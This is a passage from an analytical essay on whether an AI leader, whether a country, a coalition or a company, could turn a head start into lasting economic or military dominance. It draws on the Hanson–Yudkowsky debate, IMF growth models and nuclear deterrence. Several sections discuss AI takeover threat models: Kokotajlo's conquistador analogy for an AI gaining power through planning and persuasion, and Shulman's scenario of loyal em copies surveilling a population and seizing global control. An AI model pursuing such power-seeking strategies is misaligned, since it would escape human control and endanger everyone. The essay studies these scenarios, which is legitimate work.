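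Hanson was right that the gap within Western Europe closed, but it took generations, and a four-to-one advantage in 1860 was not small. Leaked technology also can't fully explain who caught up. Kokotajlo recalls that England passed laws to keep its industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise anyway. Much of that knowledge was available to China and India too, yet their share of manufacturing collapsed. Germany and the United States had the capital, skilled workers and independence to use what leaked, while India was under British rule and couldn't choose how to protect its weavers from British cloth.

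This makes the average lag between a leader and everyone else a poor guide for machine intelligence. A country with chip factories, power stations and AI engineers might follow the leader closely, as Germany eventually did, while a country with none of these could fall further behind every year even with access to the same papers.

### Do Hanson's three reasons apply to machines?

In *Outside View of Singularity*, the second of the June 2008 posts, Hanson suggested three reasons why the advantage of first movers has shrunk. One is that the economy has come to double in fewer generations. A group that leaves slightly more descendants than its neighbours needs many generations to displace them. If other groups take a fixed fraction of a doubling time to find similar innovations, the first group has had fewer and fewer generations to spread before they catch up.

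Suppose a generation lasts 25 years and the leading group leaves 10 percent more descendants per generation than everyone else.

| Growth mode | Generations per doubling | Growth in the leaders' relative numbers during one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 10,000 | Complete displacement |
| Farming | 36 | About 31-fold |
| Industry | 0.6 | About 6 percent |
| Ems copied once a day, with output doubling monthly | 30 | About 17-fold |

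The last row reverses the trend. A copied em doesn't need a childhood, so a successful em could have many "generations" within a month. The number of ems is limited by the supply of computers, which can't grow enormously faster than the economy that makes them. But a computer's owner could delete one em and load a better one within hours, so the best lineage could displace its rivals on existing machines. Hanson acknowledged that this reason was sensitive to generation times, and described the other two as relatively robust trends.

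His second reason is that groups have got better at sharing information. When they can't share it, a new insight spreads only if the people who have it displace those who don't. A forager could learn to plant seeds by watching a neighbour, but could not acquire the neighbour's more capable brain that way. Later in 2008, in a debate collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson attributed the smaller advantages in farming and industry mainly to leaks of information, which had grown partly because competitors shared more standards.

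A reader of the June post replied that AI might be different. Farming methods and industrial machines are easy to reverse engineer, but AI code can stay on a private server, and even a robot sold to the public could carry its code in tamper-proof hardware. The reply is largely right about a particular system, but it is less convincing about the knowledge needed to build a similar one, given how closely open models have followed closed ones. Distillation may explain part of this, though, and it requires access to the leader's model. An AI that never left its owner's laboratory would therefore be harder to copy than farming was, and in that respect closer to the forager's brain.

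Hanson's third reason is interdependence. A firm that buys parts from its rivals shares its gains with them, while competitors who need nothing from each other can easily displace each other. He thought this was why Western Europe went through the Industrial Revolution as a unit, and that such units grow as trade does. AI developers depend on others today, above all for chips. But machine workers might reduce that dependence, because a country short of engineers could copy its machine engineers instead of importing what foreign engineers make.

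India's experience also shows that trade doesn't protect everyone who trades. India traded with Britain throughout the nineteenth century and lost most of its share of manufacturing. Interdependence gives followers some protection when they supply something the leader can't easily replace. Machine minds would remove that protection from followers that supply skilled labour, but those that supply lithography machines or electricity could keep it until the leader had built its own.

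### Yudkowsky's choice of precedents

Hanson calls his method an outside view, meaning a forecast based on what happened in similar cases rather than on the details of this one. Yudkowsky objected that someone first has to decide which cases are similar. He wrote that putting human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category comes very close to assuming the conclusion.

He also distrusted extending a trend past a change in what caused it. Human engineers had produced decades of steady growth in computing power, but if they could think a million times faster, we would have no reason to expect the old rate to continue. Unlike farming and industry, which left the human brain much as it was, self-improving AI would alter its own intelligence.

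Yudkowsky thought the beginning of life was the only past event comparable in size to self-improving AI. Before then, nothing in the universe built on earlier successes. A star that burned longer did not make the next star burn longer. Then a molecule, or group of molecules, began to copy itself. Some copies contained errors, a few of the errors produced better copiers, and later improvements built on those. Every living thing today descends from that first replicator, while the other molecules in the pool, which could not gain the ability to copy themselves through learning or trade, left no descendants.

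Yudkowsky regarded human brains as the second such takeover. People can out-think the evolution of species that outweigh them a million times, and lions can't evolve guns in response to human ones. He said that farming set too low a standard for comparison.

Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist whose small team tried to improve its own tools. Engelbart realised in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build better ones still. In 1968 his team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson could hardly imagine a better opportunity for a small team to pull away from everyone else. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come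 from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought the loop in Engelbart's laboratory was too weak because better tools made the researchers somewhat more productive but no smarter. An AI's improvements, he thought, would feed directly into the mind doing the improving. Hanson gave a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and guessed that Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 percent. Hanson was less sure of his historical series, giving a chance of between a quarter and a half that it would not continue roughly as before.

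Yudkowsky's and Hanson's precedents seem to apply to different kinds of conflict. The losers in Yudkowsky's cases were molecules and animals that had no way to copy the winner. People might be in a similar position if a machine intelligence acted on its own against humanity, since nobody can install its improvements in a human brain. But when one company or country competes with another, the loser can copy the winner's methods, or steal its software and run it. Hanson's cases are the better guide to that kind of competition, as long as people on both sides stay in control of their machines. This condition is important because the more a group relies on machines to compete, the harder it may be for its members to stay in control.

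### Conquests by small forces

Farmers and factory owners gained their advantages over generations, but conquerors have sometimes gained theirs in a few years. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo uses three cases from the early sixteenth century to argue that a small group with only a moderate advantage can defeat a much larger society.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, lost control of the capital, escaped, and returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor at a meeting he had described as peaceful. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had around a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and used them to seize ports around the Indian Ocean. His opponents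 also had gunpowder, and in some battles they had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of the Europeans' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then gone home. He suggests that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests in places such as the Canary Islands. An AI with a similar advantage in planning and persuasion might not need new weapons to gain power.

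Matthew Barnett, a commenter on the post, argued that disease was the main cause. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, killed the emperor and his heir, and set off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had technology no better than the Aztecs' or Incas'. Barnett attributed the delay to Africans' immunity to Old World diseases.

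Kokotajlo replied that even a 90 percent fall in population would have left Pizarro enormously outnumbered, so a force that seemed to beat a society 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size. Barnett answered that when most of a society's people die, its chain of command also collapses, survivors are sick or caring for the sick, and nobody tends the crops. He seems right that a tenth of the population may have had far less than a tenth of the power. But smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had made his most important alliance, according to Kokotajlo, and it played no part in Afonso's victories. Kokotajlo briefly limited his claim to times of chaos, then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

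The sources make it hard to judge how much cunning contributed. Much of the story comes from the Spaniards' own letters and memoirs, and Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that these present an exploitative conquest as a just war and portray the local people as childlike. Writers justifying the conquest had a strong reason to make their commanders look clever and their opponents gullible.

Kokotajlo also denies that he picked only successes, because he had guessed that a third case must exist before he found Afonso. But he was looking for another success, and some small expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cuba's governor had sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, which left his plan to control the region's trade seriously incomplete.

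The three cases do show that counting soldiers on each side can be badly misleading. About 99 percent of the army that took the Aztec capital was local. Many of those soldiers had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies. A leader in machine intelligence might likewise gain more from its rivals' quarrels than from its own strength. But its rivals would have to be divided and underestimate it, and governments may be less likely to underestimate it after years of reading about dangerous AI.

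### Lags in weapons races

The conquistadors' opponents had little time to copy them, whereas modern great powers have usually had time to copy their rivals. Kokotajlo thinks several of the great powers of 1910 could each have taken over most of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not stood in the way. A few countries were always close to the lead, and they kept each other in check.

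They did this partly by copying new weapons within a few years. Britain's HMS *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete, entered service in December 1906, and Germany's first equivalent followed in October 1909. The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did so in August 1949. The United States first tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb in November 1952, three years before the Soviet Union first tested a comparable two-stage design.

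The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, even though it had spies in the Manhattan Project. Stolen knowledge saved its scientists some work, but they still had to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants. A rival that stole an AI model but lacked the computers to run it would be in a similar position.

It is much harder to say how long such a rival would need in a faster economy. Four years is a little over a quarter of a 15-year doubling time. If lags shrink in proportion to the doubling time, as Hanson's first reason assumes, the rival would need about two days in an economy that doubles every week, or eight days in one that doubles every month. If the rival's factories still took four years to build, the leader's economy could double 48 times before they opened, even at one doubling a month. We can't tell from past weapons races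 which case is closer to the truth, because none of them took place during so large a change in the speed of growth.

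## How a head start changes the economic gap between countries

If two countries follow the same growth path and one is L years ahead, the follower's output today equals the leader's output L years ago. The gap between them is therefore the leader's growth since then. If output doubles every d years, the leader produces 2^(L/d) times as much as the follower.

| Lead (L) | Doubling time (d) | Leader's output relative to the follower's |
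|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 15 years | 4 times |
| 1 year | 15 years | 1.05 times |
| 3 months | 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 year | 1 month | 4,096 times |

At the recent rate of world economic growth, a country one year ahead of its rival produces about 5 percent more, a gap the rival may hardly notice. If output doubled every month, as Hanson thought it might after the next transition, a one-year lead would amount to twelve doublings, or about 4,000 times the rival's output.

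The economic gap created by a one-year head start would take the whole year to open. Suppose two equal economies are growing slowly and, in January, one starts doubling every month. It is twice as large as the other by February and 4,096 times as large by the following January, when the other also starts doubling every month. After that, both grow at the same pace and the ratio stays constant.

### When growth keeps speeding up

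Growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking is called superexponential. A simple formula for it is

Y = K / (T − t)

where Y is output, t is the date, K sets the scale and T is the date at which the formula gives infinite output. As with Shulman's equation, the formula must stop being true before then. A follower L years behind has output of K / (T − t + L), and dividing one by the other gives a ratio of 1 + L/(T − t). The table shows this ratio for a one-year lead.

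| Time until the leader's limit date | Time the leader's next doubling takes | Leader's output relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 33 years | 17 years | 1.03 times |
| 10 years | 5 years | 1.1 times |
| 1 year | 6 months | 2 times |
| About 5 weeks | 18 days | 11 times |

A smooth, gradual start can still lead to a wide gap between countries. This path has no jumps, and it counts as a slow takeoff on Christiano's test because output completes a four-year doubling two years before the first one-year doubling begins. Yet a follower that watched only its distance from the leader would have little warning. The leader's advantage takes 23 years to grow from 3 percent to 10 percent, and then less than ten years to become elevenfold.

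Physical limits cap the gap because energy and materials run out long before output becomes infinite. Suppose growth starts at 3 percent a year and stops when output is M times its starting level. A one-year lead then makes the leader's economy at most 1 + 0.03M times as large as the follower's. If the limit is 100 times the starting output, the maximum ratio is 4, and if it is 1,000 times, the maximum is 31. The follower reaches the same limit a year after the leader, and the gap closes.

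### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson used this kind of growth to examine whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through its economy alone. He described his conclusions as tentative and left out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

Davidson's argument begins with machines that can do all mental and physical work. At present a country can't turn extra output into extra workers very quickly, but it could quickly build more of these machines, which would produce more output and so pay for still more machines. Davidson expects this loop, together with the ones that already drive growth, to make growth faster and faster. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

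His starting model leaves out trade and copying. Each country's growth rate is proportional to its own output, which gives the same formula as before, with larger economies closer to their limit dates. A larger economy is therefore years ahead of a smaller one on the same growth path. If one economy is 50 percent larger than another and initially grows at 3 percent a year, the smaller one initially grows at 2 percent and is almost 17 years behind. The larger economy produces six times as much as the smaller one after 30 years and 51 times as much after 33 years.

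Davidson makes the same point with a simpler calculation in a footnote to the version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that he posted for discussion. If two economies grow at 3 percent a year and one is 50 percent larger, it is 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, the same 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the other country and over 99 percent of their combined output.

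The assumption that bigger countries grow faster is hard to accept without qualification. Small countries have often kept pace with large ones by importing what they don't make and borrowing ideas from abroad. Davidson's own objections to his model begin with this assumption.

### Trade and the need for a majority

If countries trade freely, the size of their trading bloc is what matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while all other countries kept trading with each other, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world through size alone, a country needs to start with more than half of world output.

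Davidson thinks the leading AI country might come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce over 70 percent of world output. The same increase would give China two thirds. Britain is a weak precedent, because its rise took four centuries and never brought it near a majority. Even in manufacturing, where it was strongest, its share peaked at about 23 percent, according to Bairoch's estimates.

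A coalition starts closer to producing half of world output than a single country does. Davidson notes that the United States and its allies already produce more than half, but the shares he lists for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to only 50.5 percent. The next table applies his formula to blocs of different sizes, assuming that each starts at 3 percent growth and exchanges neither goods nor technology with the rest of the world.

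| Bloc's share of world output at the start | Equivalent lead in time | Share when its output doubles in a year | Share when its output doubles in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 8 months | 57% | 83% |
| 60% | 17 years | 90% | 99% |
| 73% | 56 years | 97% | Over 99% |

A bare majority becomes overwhelming only if growth gets extremely fast. By the time the bloc's output doubles in a month, it is 200 times its starting level. Davidson finds it plausible that machines and factories could eventually double in weeks. But the bloc would have to hold together until then, and it would lose its majority if Japan or Britain left.

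Members of a bloc might also worry that some of them will later be left behind. If 51 of 100 equal participants can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can do the same to the other 25. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country could use its government to stop part of its economy from breaking away.

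### Chips and other things a leader can't make

No country makes everything its growth depends on. Making advanced chips, for example, requires lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and many other production steps take place in different countries. A leading country that suddenly stopped trading would have to recreate all of this production itself.

Davidson imagines that a complete break in trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leading country with more than half of world output still has more than half, and if its output is doubling every few months, the country soon recovers. Because the leader could survive a break, it can also demand better terms for continuing to trade, or withdraw gradually.

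This depends on everyone losing about the same share of their output. Suppose the leader produces 70 units and the rest of the world 30. If the break causes the leader to lose two thirds of its output and the others only a fifth, the leader is left with about 23 units and the others with 24, so the leader no longer has a majority. A leader in software whose rivals make the chips could easily be in this position.

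In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson suggested that ASML could refuse a poor offer, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. A critic replied that the leader could buy ASML, hack it or hire away its suppliers. Davidson thought replacing ASML would still take many months, because its factories contain years of its suppliers' work. He conceded that ASML's bargaining power would disappear if the leader could keep everyone else from catching up for years.

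### How fast others can copy

Davidson finds imitation the most convincing objection. A follower can buy the leader's product and take it apart to learn how it works, instead of having to discover the technology itself. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed.

A government that wanted to preserve its country's lead would have to restrict its own companies' sales of technology abroad. Suppose an American firm can sell a robot design to a German manufacturer for $1 billion. The firm keeps the money, but the United States as a whole ends up with a smaller share of future world output. Competing firms will make such sales unless the government forbids it, and a ban would make the country poorer in the short run.

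Most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI would be most profitable when it directs production elsewhere. If it shows German workers how to build robots in German factories, those robots, and the robots they build in turn, would be in Germany. American companies might own them, but the German government could tax them.

Kokotajlo argued that the pace of leaks would increase much less than the pace of research, and the critic in the discussion applied this argument to copying products. Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, which should speed up copying as much as invention. They realised that they had been imagining different followers. The critic assumed that followers had only human engineers, or AI well behind the leader's, while Davidson assumed that they could rent or build AI nearly as good as the leader's.

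Davidson then conceded that in a very fast software explosion, AI six months behind might be too weak to copy the leader's products in time. But software will eventually approach its limits, after which followers' AI will be about as good as the leader's. If factories are still multiplying slowly at that point, followers will have years to catch up. The critic expected the industrial expansion to begin sooner and go much faster.

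A lead of length L gives the leader 2^(L/d) times as much industry as the follower, where d is the time industry takes to double. Davidson estimates that factories and machines would at first double about once a year, so a six-month lead would give the leader 1.4 times as much industry. If they doubled once a month, the same lead would give it 64 times as much. A large lead in software could therefore matter little to the economic balance as long as physical production still grew slowly.

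Davidson concluded that the leading country could probably outgrow the world if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, but he was unsure whether it would. He thought the most likely case was an American-led coalition extending today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries, though a small group that had seized power might also try.

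### A company on its own

A company might find it easier than a country to refuse sales that help its rivals, but it starts with almost no factories. Davidson puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion of capital and had nine months before a rival caught up. To exceed the world's current stock in that time, it would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings.

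Davidson originally thought this unlikely because he expected doublings to take about a year when AI first matched human abilities. After a reader questioned counting from that point, he agreed that the count should start after the software explosion, when the company would have much better AI and more experience with robots. In the scenario he then described, a company with a six-month lead and $250 billion of capital would need almost eleven doublings in six months, or one every 17 days on average, so the monthly doublings he assumed at the start would have to speed up considerably. He still thought the company would probably fail on economic grounds alone, and he also thought governments would have strong reasons to stop it.

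### Making a temporary gap permanent

If every country eventually reaches the same technological limits, even a hundredfold economic gap closes once the followers catch up. Davidson points out that a leader could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. One such resource is the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90 percent of world output when large-scale expansion into space became possible might claim 90 percent of the solar system's energy, and keep it after other countries caught up technologically.

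It is less clear that claiming resources could create a gap in the first place. If each country takes resources in proportion to its output, a country with 60 percent of output gets 60 percent of the energy. Davidson leaves open whether the first country to arrive could take much more than its proportional share.

### Rich and poor countries without a race

A gap can also widen when nobody has a head start. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, modelled a rich and a poor region that receive the same technology on the same day. Output in each region is

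Y = A × K^α × [e^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−e)^(1/σ) × (bZ)^((σ−1)/σ)]^((1−α)σ/(σ−1))

Here L is the number of workers, not a lead in time. K is ordinary capital such as buildings, Z is the stock of "robots", which include AI software, and b is how productive each robot is. The constants α and e set the weights of capital and labour. A is general productivity, the only thing that differs between the regions. The poor region has a lower A, so its output per person starts at a fifteenth of the rich region's.

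The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace workers with robots. In the model, the number of robots per worker is proportional to the wage raised to the power σ. If wages are ten times as high in the rich region, firms there use ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1, and a thousand times as many when σ is 3.

Alonso and colleagues then double b in both regions and report that the rich region's output per person eventually rises by about 39 percent when σ is 3. The other figures in the table come from solving their equations with the same settings.

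| σ | Gain in the rich region | Gain in the poor region | Ratio of rich to poor afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 15 |
| 2 | 15% | 1% | 17 |
| 3 | 39% | 0.15% | 21 |

The poor region gains so little when σ is 3 because it hardly uses robots. Robots account for 4 percent of income in the rich region at the start and about 0.02 percent in the poor one. A machine may be well worth buying to replace a worker paid $60,000 but not to replace one paid $4,000.

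Data on industrial robots give this mechanism some support. Across 43 countries in 2010, those with 1 percent higher wages had about 1.65 percent more robots per manufacturing worker. Alonso and colleagues consider a σ between 1.5 and 3 plausible, but they didn't try to estimate it rigorously. Poorer countries have also been buying robots quickly. Middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from about 5 percent in 2010 to almost 24 percent in 2016, largely because of China.

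If robots keep improving, the equations imply that the rich region could eventually keep growing by using machines to build machines, without any more workers. With σ at 3, this would take robots about four times as productive as at the start. The poor region would need robots about 55 times as productive, because its low general productivity makes each one less useful. If robots doubled in productivity every two years, the poor region would be able to grow this way seven or eight years after the rich one, even though both had the same technology all along.

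### Capital that moves to rich countries

The transition to the new level can hurt the poor region. When robots improve, investors can earn the most where wages are high, so savings leave the poor region to fund robots and buildings in the rich one. With σ at 3, the poor region's output falls in absolute terms for a while, and its wages take longer to recover than the rich region's.

But the people who sent their savings abroad now own claims on very productive machines. In the long run, the poor region consumes more than it produces and pays for the difference with its foreign income. When Alonso and colleagues blocked capital flows between the regions in their model, the poor region avoided most of the disruption but lost almost all of its long-run gain in consumption. A government that bans investment abroad to protect local industry could therefore make its people poorer.

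In a more elaborate version of the model, workers are either skilled or unskilled, robots can replace only the unskilled, and the poor region exports goods that depend on unskilled labour. Cheap robots push down the price of those exports, and the poor region's output can fall permanently. If robots replaced skilled workers instead, prices would move in the poor region's favour. That case may fit today's AI better, since AI can write software but can't harvest vegetables. Robots with better AI could later replace unskilled workers and push the poor region's export prices down again.

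The model also treats machines as equipment that each region has to buy and maintain. That is reasonable for a robot arm, but running an AI program for another hour may cost less than even a very low hourly wage. In that case, the model overestimates how long poor countries would wait to use such programs.

### Estimates for the next decade

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), another IMF working paper, estimates how much AI would add to output over ten years. It gives each region a productivity gain based on exposure, the share of jobs whose tasks overlap with what AI can do; preparedness, which covers things like internet infrastructure and skills; and access, the ability to obtain the chips, data and software. It then uses a model of the world economy to estimate the effects on trade and investment, once with a large AI effect and once with a small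 one.

| Region | Extra output after ten years, large effect | Small effect |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

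The United States gains twice as much as low-income countries, but both gains are small. Even with the large effect, the ratio between them widens by less than 3 percent, so a country fifteen times as rich as another would become about 15.4 times as rich. The unequal gains follow directly from the team's assumption that productivity gains are proportional to AI exposure. In the United States, 43 percent of jobs in industries such as farming and manufacturing are highly exposed to AI, compared with 17 percent in low-income countries. The team notes that this approach may understate China's gains, because its factories could benefit from AI-controlled machines that a count of exposed jobs leaves out.

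These estimates apply to AI as a useful tool in an economy that still depends on human labour. They are of little use for predicting a transition in which machines replace most workers, where the mechanisms in Alonso's and Davidson's models would be much stronger.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is more worried. In December 2025, it warned that AI could reverse a long trend of poorer countries catching up with richer ones (UNDP, *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence*, 2025). Its regional chief economist, Philip Schellekens, told reporters that AI was "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries" (Khaleej Times, *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns*, 2025).

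UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* focuses largely on who is ready to use AI. It reports that AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70 percent of them in developing countries. But two in three people use AI in some rich countries, compared with only about 5 percent in many of the poorest. Developing countries can account for most users despite this gap because the category includes both China and Chad. AI may well help large middle-income countries keep up with rich ones while the poorest fall further behind both.

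UNDP also expects much larger gains than the IMF team does. It thinks AI could add around 2 percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. If that lasted ten years, it would raise output by about 20 percent, compared with the IMF team's 3 to 3.5 percent for China and the rest of emerging Asia. The gains UNDP expects could help the region catch up with rich countries faster, unless those countries gained even more.

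By the IMF's estimates, AI would slow convergence between countries but not reverse it. An emerging Asian economy that grows 2 percentage points faster than the United States gains about 20 percent on it in a decade, and AI would reduce that gain by a little over 2 percentage points. The reversal that UNDP fears would require a more disruptive change, such as machines that make cheap labour unattractive to foreign manufacturers. The IMF's estimates don't rule out such a change, because the productivity gains in them are too small to cause it.

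### What would narrow the gap

Cheap access to good models shortens the follower's lag. When Cerutti and colleagues assumed that export restrictions halved the productivity gains of low-income and emerging economies other than China, those economies lost about 1 percentage point of output on average, and the American gain became more than three times that of low-income countries. Openly released models narrow the gap. The best open models are six to eight months behind the best closed ones, so a country that can download them need not be much further behind than that in software. Cerutti and colleagues also pointed to DeepSeek, whose cheaply trained model suggested that a developer could compete without the largest budgets and best chips.

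A free model is of little use to a clinic without electricity or staff who can check its answers. In the IMF team's model, raising poorer countries' preparedness to the level of the best-prepared country in their group narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, recommend that poorer countries invest in people's ability to learn and adapt, and that AI programmes provide access and also lower the cost of learning and implementation. Countries below a certain level of human capital need this help most.

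Foreign ownership helps the follower even if its own industry never catches up. Suppose people in the follower country own a share f of the leader's economy and receive that share of its output. However large the leader's economy becomes, the leader's income can't exceed (1 − f)/f times the follower's. With a 5 percent share the limit is 19 to 1, and with 10 percent it is 9 to 1. In Davidson's model, the output gap can grow with no obvious limit except physical ones, so even a small stake would greatly reduce the income gap.

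But poor countries have little to invest, and shares will already be expensive once everyone expects a boom. The benefits may also go to the few households that own foreign assets. In Alonso's model, labour's share of the poor region's total income falls substantially as foreign earnings grow. A public fund that paid every citizen would spread the benefits more widely. The leading country must also keep honouring foreigners' claims, and it has less reason to do so once it no longer needs foreign money.

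Transfers could achieve the same thing without prior investment. In Alonso's model with σ at 3, the rich region gains 39 percent and, if both regions have the same population, could then restore the original ratio of 15 to 1 by giving away less than 2 percent of its output. If the poor region had five times as many people, the transfer would be about 7 percent, and the rich region would still be far better off than before.

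The obstacle to large transfers between countries is political. Alonso and colleagues think such transfers are much less plausible than transfers within a country. Even domestic redistribution involves a trade-off between equality and efficiency, and *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) finds that this trade-off varies with a country's public finances and the age of its population.

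## When a lead becomes control over rivals, and how rivals respond

A huge economic lead doesn't by itself give a country control over a nuclear-armed rival. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't make Russia give up anything its government considers vital. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security, gave this example in an 80,000 Hours interview about AI and nuclear weapons. Russia can threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war, and a dispute between nuclear powers tends to favour the side that cares more about it, even if the other side is much richer.

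To gain that control, the leader would have to take away its rivals' ability to retaliate. It would also have to produce enough weapons, soldiers or robots to enforce its orders. The United States lost the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better technology than its opponents. The people running the project would also have to keep control at home throughout, or someone else would end up with whatever they had won.

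A modest technical lead is unlikely to give a state control over its rivals. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) pointed out that a state with slightly older weapons, including nuclear ones, can still deter a rival with better drones. They thought an intelligence explosion could create a larger advantage, because a rival only months behind might be many generations of weapons behind. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs at intervals of three to eight years. They argued that with gaps that long, a leader whose research had sped up enormously could secure a monopoly on military power.

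The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and didn't use it to conquer anyone. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to ethics and partly to politics, since American leaders doubted that the public would accept an unprovoked nuclear attack. But Shulman and Armstrong noted that keeping the monopoly by force would also have killed a great many people and used up a great many resources. A leader that could disarm its rivals with few deaths and few resources would have less reason to hold back.

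### A national project run by copies

In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Shulman imagined a national project that might meet all these requirements. The country controls a large share of the world's computers and runs ems copied only from people it considers loyal. Some of the copies operate military robots and automated vehicles while others watch the population, so rebellion becomes impossible. As today, foreign governments can't attack without starting a nuclear war. Protected from attack, the copies do billions of person-years of research by running thousands or millions of times faster than people. They then build new infrastructure within days and extend their control to the rest of the planet.

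The scenario explains control at home much better than control abroad. Shulman described how the leader's nuclear weapons would protect the project, but not how the copies would deal with other countries' nuclear weapons. He was relying on the research to produce a way to do this.

Hanson thought a leading nation might at most dominate the world as Britain once had, and that self-interest would discourage it from wanton destruction. Shulman answered that self-interest protects people whom the powerful can trade with or tax. That protection would weaken if human labour became worth less than the cost of keeping someone alive. He expected most leaders to plan at first only to disarm others, and to kill only if necessary to stop rivals from developing the same technology.

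Hanson mainly replied that ems are not intrinsically more disruptive to the world order than most technologies that displace competitors by lowering costs. He argued that firms and nations would adopt ems because they were profitable, whereas nuclear weapons are useful only for war. Shulman doubted that governments would treat ems so casually. He thought a government would sooner let private citizens own nuclear missiles than knowingly allow uncontrolled development of a technology that could make people unemployable and upset the military balance.

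A machine that can do engineering cheaply lowers the cost of both tractors and missiles, and its owner can choose which to build. The military use is more dangerous when the owner can build a decisive arsenal before anyone else has an equally cheap machine, which requires a lead longer than the time it takes to build the arsenal.

### Does expecting total war cause it?

Hanson also worried about the effect of talking this way. In *Total Tech Wars*, a post from the same debate, he wrote that people can frame any new technology as a battle, and that a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does. A government that thinks another will use every advantage to destroy it will refuse to share technology, divert money to weapons and suppress dissent. The other government will see this and do the same. He added that governments have wasted a lot of money on technological races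 because they overestimate the benefits of being first.

Hanson allowed for an exception if one group made the last breakthrough in modelling brain cells when computers were already very cheap. That group could gain enormous wealth, and if it also believed it was in a total war, it might turn that wealth into an overwhelming military advantage. Anyone with good reason to expect this might have to prepare for war too. This is a case of hardware overhang, so Hanson's optimism depended partly on sufficiently cheap computers being the last requirement to be met.

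Yudkowsky replied that expectations matter only under certain conditions. If technology improves smoothly enough, nobody can take everything, whatever the participants expect. If progress is somewhat steeper, expectations are decisive, because participants who share their discoveries stay close together, while one that hoards its own can pull ahead. But progress might also have cliffs, where a single discovery lets its owner take over even if everyone had shared everything until the day before. Yudkowsky thought AI had cliffs, but Hanson said he was still waiting to hear the argument for that.

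AI progress since then looks more like the middle case. Open models have stayed within six to eight months of the best closed ones, partly because their developers can learn from what the leaders release. If that continues, Hanson's warning about self-fulfilling fears is more relevant than in the other two cases. But smooth progress so far doesn't rule out an abrupt jump later.

### Finding every nuclear weapon

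Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether AGI would break the nuclear deterrence that has kept the superpowers from fighting each other. Deterrence depends on the second strike, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to defeat a second strike. The attacker could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles the rival launches in reply.

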